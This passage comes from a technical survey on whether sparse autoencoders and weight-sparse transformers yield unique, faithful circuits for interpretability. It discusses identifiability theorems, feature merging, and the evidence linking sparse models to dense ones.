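If the dictionary is known, finding the code for one token is a sparse regression in which the activation vector is the outcome, the dictionary's directions are the variables and their strengths are the coefficients. An SAE has to solve this regression for every token while also learning the directions. Finding a circuit over SAE features therefore takes two sparse searches, first for the features and then for the circuit, as when Yin and colleagues run CircuitLasso on SAE features. The second search cannot correct errors in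 the dictionary learned by the first.

### When the data determine the features

Even with a fixed dictionary, two codes can fit an activation equally well. Suppose the dictionary contains two perpendicular unit vectors, A and B, and also (A + B)/√2. The activation A + B then has two exact codes. One gives A and B a strength of 1 each, and the other gives (A + B)/√2 a strength of √2.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites a classical theorem by Donoho and Elad that rules this out for sparse enough codes. The code is guaranteed to be unique if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features are active, where μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. In a dictionary of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.033 however the directions are arranged, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features per token.

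Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a dictionary of this size with 40 active features. They prove a weaker result that considers only the combinations of features that actually occur. It has four conditions:

- **Accuracy:** the SAE reconstructs almost every activation with a small error.
- **Nearly perpendicular features:** take the active features of any two tokens together. For every code that uses only those features, the squared length of the reconstruction is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the squared length of the code.
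- **Varied combinations:** each feature is sometimes the only one that two tokens share, and any two features sometimes occur apart.
- **Varied strengths:** within each combination, the strengths vary freely over some range.

Two SAEs that meet these conditions learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the features. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The second condition matters because if two different codes reconstructed the same token exactly, their difference would reconstruct zero, which is impossible if δ is below 1.

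Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type with different random seeds and measured how much their active features overlapped. They did this on synthetic data with a known dictionary and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M. Each row of the table adds one change to the SAE in the row above.

| Type of SAE | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
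|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, positive strengths only | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on overlapping directions | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| Encoder that refines the code in five steps | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs agree on about 23 of the 40 active features on a token. The last type is almost perfectly stable on synthetic data but the least stable on Pythia, even though it has the lowest error there. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. None of the SAEs comes close to meeting the accuracy condition on Pythia, since they all miss about 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length.

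Other theorems do prove recovery of the true features, but under stronger conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, for example, assumes a limit on how many features each data point contains. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a wide enough SAE recovers the true features uniquely in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no activation contains more than one feature.

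### How sparsity merges features

Stable features can still be wrong, because the same error can occur in every run. Suppose that A and B are two features that the model really uses, and that a token contains both at strength 1. Representing them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A merged feature in the direction (A + B)/√2 reconstructs the token equally well with a strength of √2, which gives a penalty of about 1.41λ. If A and B often occur together, the penalty favours giving the pair its own feature. Till (2024) warned in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that SAEs might learn common combinations of features for this reason.

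Limiting the number of active features can also merge features, but it does so through the reconstruction error. In an example by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with B on another 40%, and neither occurs on the other 20%. The SAE has two features but can use only one per token.

| Dictionary | Error when A is alone | Error when both occur | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
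| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6A + 0.4B (rescaled to length 1) and B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| A and (A + B)/√2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary has the largest error. The paper's calculation keeps the second direction fixed at B. If that direction can also change, the SAE can eliminate the error, as the last row shows.

This would mislead a circuit search. If a later head reads only A, the circuit over the last dictionary shows two inputs to that head, each of which matters on half the tokens that contain A. If the head reads only B, the circuit shows an input that also carries A, and ablating that input removes both A and B.

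Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that, for perpendicular features and a simple type of SAE, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error whenever some inputs contain more features than the SAE can use. Training therefore moves away from it. They also simulated 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active features reached an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. With the limit set to 11, the SAE learned the correct features exactly.

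Setting the limit too high also mixed features, although many were still learned correctly. Lowering the limit to 11 during training fixed the rest, but SAEs that started with too low a limit never fully recovered.

In a real model, nobody knows the right limit on the number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking for the limit at which the dictionary's directions are closest to perpendicular, because directions that mix in the same feature become more alike. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this points to a limit of 200 to 250 active features, while most public SAEs use fewer than 100. In some layers the measure barely changes over a wide range of limits, so they recommend it mainly for ruling out limits that are clearly too low.

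Dictionary size also matters. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features mixes parts of the missing features into correlated features that it does have. A stronger L1 penalty prevents this only when the correlation is positive and weak. To detect the problem in language models, they added 64 features to trained SAEs and checked whether the old features shifted along the new directions as training continued. They found this shift at every size they tried, from 128 to 65,536 features, but it was much smaller in the larger SAEs.

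Larger dictionaries have a different problem, absorption, which the sparsity penalty does cause. A feature for US cities may stay inactive on "Detroit" because a more specific feature already covers it. A circuit would then be missing an edge on such tokens.

Features can also distort the connections between components. Cross-layer transcoders, a related tool, use sparse features to predict the outputs of MLP layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with a known circuit to show that these transcoders can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations that gives the same output.

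A researcher can avoid the first sparse search by keeping neurons as the components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features. Using neurons removes the uncertainty about the dictionary, but not the correlations and redundancy among the neurons.

### Training models with sparse weights

The other option is to change the model. An early example is brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises connections by their length as well as their weight. It also periodically swaps neurons to shorten the connections. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compares it with four other training methods on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The circuits were meant to detect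 closed loops, such as those that distinguish an 8 from a 3. Nainani reports that modular training gave sparser circuits in less time, and that these circuits performed better on the task. But better task performance does not establish that the network uses the circuit.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applies a stricter constraint to language models trained on Python code. After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. It keeps all the weights at the start of training and gradually fewer as training continues. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

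The team then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. Each component is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream. Each has a gate that can be open or closed, and the search minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of open gates. A closed gate fixes the component at its average value over the training data.

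At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training data. The string-closing circuit has 12 components and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks and another records their type. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

The comparison counts edges, meaning non-zero weights between components in the circuit. Dense models have far more weights between the same components, so part of the difference may come from fewer connections per component rather than fewer components.

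Gao and colleagues tested whether each circuit was sufficient by running it with everything else ablated. They tested whether it was necessary by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. They also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. One attention head counts nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because it tests the proposed mechanism on new inputs, without ablating anything.

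The models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve both, but the team has not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Sparse weights and uniqueness

A sparse model has fewer edges and therefore fewer candidate circuits, but a small circuit may not be the only one that performs the task. In small networks trained on Boolean tasks, sparsity correlated only weakly with whether the circuit was unique. The main size comparison in the OpenAI work does not test uniqueness. A direct test would prune the same model many times with different seeds and measure how much the resulting circuits overlap.

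Drori's circuits for the simplified IOI task came from pruning one weight-sparse model 100 times with different seeds. Many failed on the same-gender prompts and others did not, so even in a sparse model, pruning can find circuits that behave differently from one another on new prompts. Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

Drori's replication also qualifies the result about size. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, but on the third, only two of the three sparse models did. Circuits can be so small partly because normalization amplifies the few signals that remain after pruning. When Drori fixed the amplification at its value in the complete model, reaching the same loss required much larger circuits.

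Sparse training does not eliminate redundancy either. In the bracket-counting model, a head in a later layer computed essentially the same signal as the head in the circuit. Gao and colleagues removed the later head by hand and strengthened the remaining head's signal to compensate. This simplification is reasonable because they checked that the two signals were nearly interchangeable, but the resulting circuit omits a head that the original model uses.

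*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found similar signs in another sparse model. It extracted a 20-neuron circuit for each of 16 prompts. Fourteen of the circuits gave the target word at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. But ablating the circuit cut the full model's probability for the word by at least 80% in only 11 cases. For some prompts, the model could evidently predict the word by another route.

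### Intermediate variables that the data determine

*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) proves that, for one kind of model, a sparse intermediate step can be recovered from inputs and outputs alone. In this model, the first stage marks where certain patterns, called motifs, occur in the input, and the second computes the output from those marks. In the paper's main example, the input is a noisy image of digits arranged in a circle, the motifs are the digits, and the output lists them in order. On average, only 4.5 of the 100,000 possible marks (10 digits at 10,000 positions) are present.

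A network with the same two stages learns only from images and their correct outputs, and never sees the marks. The theorem says that if its output error is below ε, the error in its marks is below kε for some constant k. This requires five conditions:

- **Locality:** whether the first stage marks a position depends only on a small window around it.
- **Matching sparsity:** the network makes as many marks, on average, as the true process.
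- **Separation:** motifs never occur close together.
- **Sufficiency:** the exact appearance of a motif is independent of how the motifs are arranged, so only the marks help to predict the output. The background must also look statistically the same everywhere.
- **Necessity:** with a probability of at least α, deleting or changing a single motif produces another plausible arrangement with a different output.

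Without the sparsity condition, the first stage could pass the whole image to the second, which would then do all the computation. With the condition, the network needs every mark it is allowed, so any error means it misses some motifs or confuses two kinds. Sufficiency ensures that such errors affect motifs regardless of the arrangement, and necessity ensures that some of them change the correct output.

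The bound is very loose. The constant k grows with the size of the window, the square of the number of kinds of motif and 1/α². For the digit task with α = 0.1, these factors alone multiply to about 11 million, so the output error would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. The networks did much better than the bound guarantees in experiments on synthetic tasks, locating the motifs with over 90% accuracy, although some of these tasks violate the separation condition.

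The theorem identifies what the first stage computes, but not the stage's weights or internal circuit. Its conditions also exclude much of what makes circuit search difficult. If either of two motifs were always enough to determine the output, deleting one would change nothing, and the necessity condition could fail. Attention violates locality because it can bring in information from anywhere in the preceding text. Sparsity can therefore determine an intermediate variable when the process meets these conditions, but the theorem does not cover an ordinary language model.

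### From purpose-built models to ordinary ones

A circuit found in a model trained to be sparse may reveal little about how an ordinary model works. Two models can solve the same task in different ways, and a constraint strong enough to simplify the circuits may also change the algorithm. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives this concern some support. It finds that many single non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models.

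Gao and colleagues offer evidence that sparse and dense models are related. The two kinds of model tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained with different seeds. This is weak evidence, since models with different mechanisms can make similar errors. Dense models of similar ability also make mistakes on long lists, as the sparse model does. They may also average over brackets, although other mechanisms could fail in the same way.

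The third and most direct evidence comes from what they call bridges, which are maps that translate a sparse model's activations into those of an existing dense model, and back, at every layer. They trained the bridges together with the sparse model, then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

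These edits show that the dense model contains a corresponding signal and responds to it, but not that it produces and uses that signal through the same edges as the sparse model. To test the edges, a researcher could change one translated signal in the dense model and check whether later signals change as the sparse circuit predicts. Until such tests succeed, a circuit from a sparse model is best treated as a hypothesis about the dense one.

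The objection doesn't apply if people use the sparse model itself, but the cost makes that unlikely for the most capable systems. A post about the OpenAI work, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train special models a downside, accepted because it makes the circuits "really clean". Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of reproducing everything a large model does.
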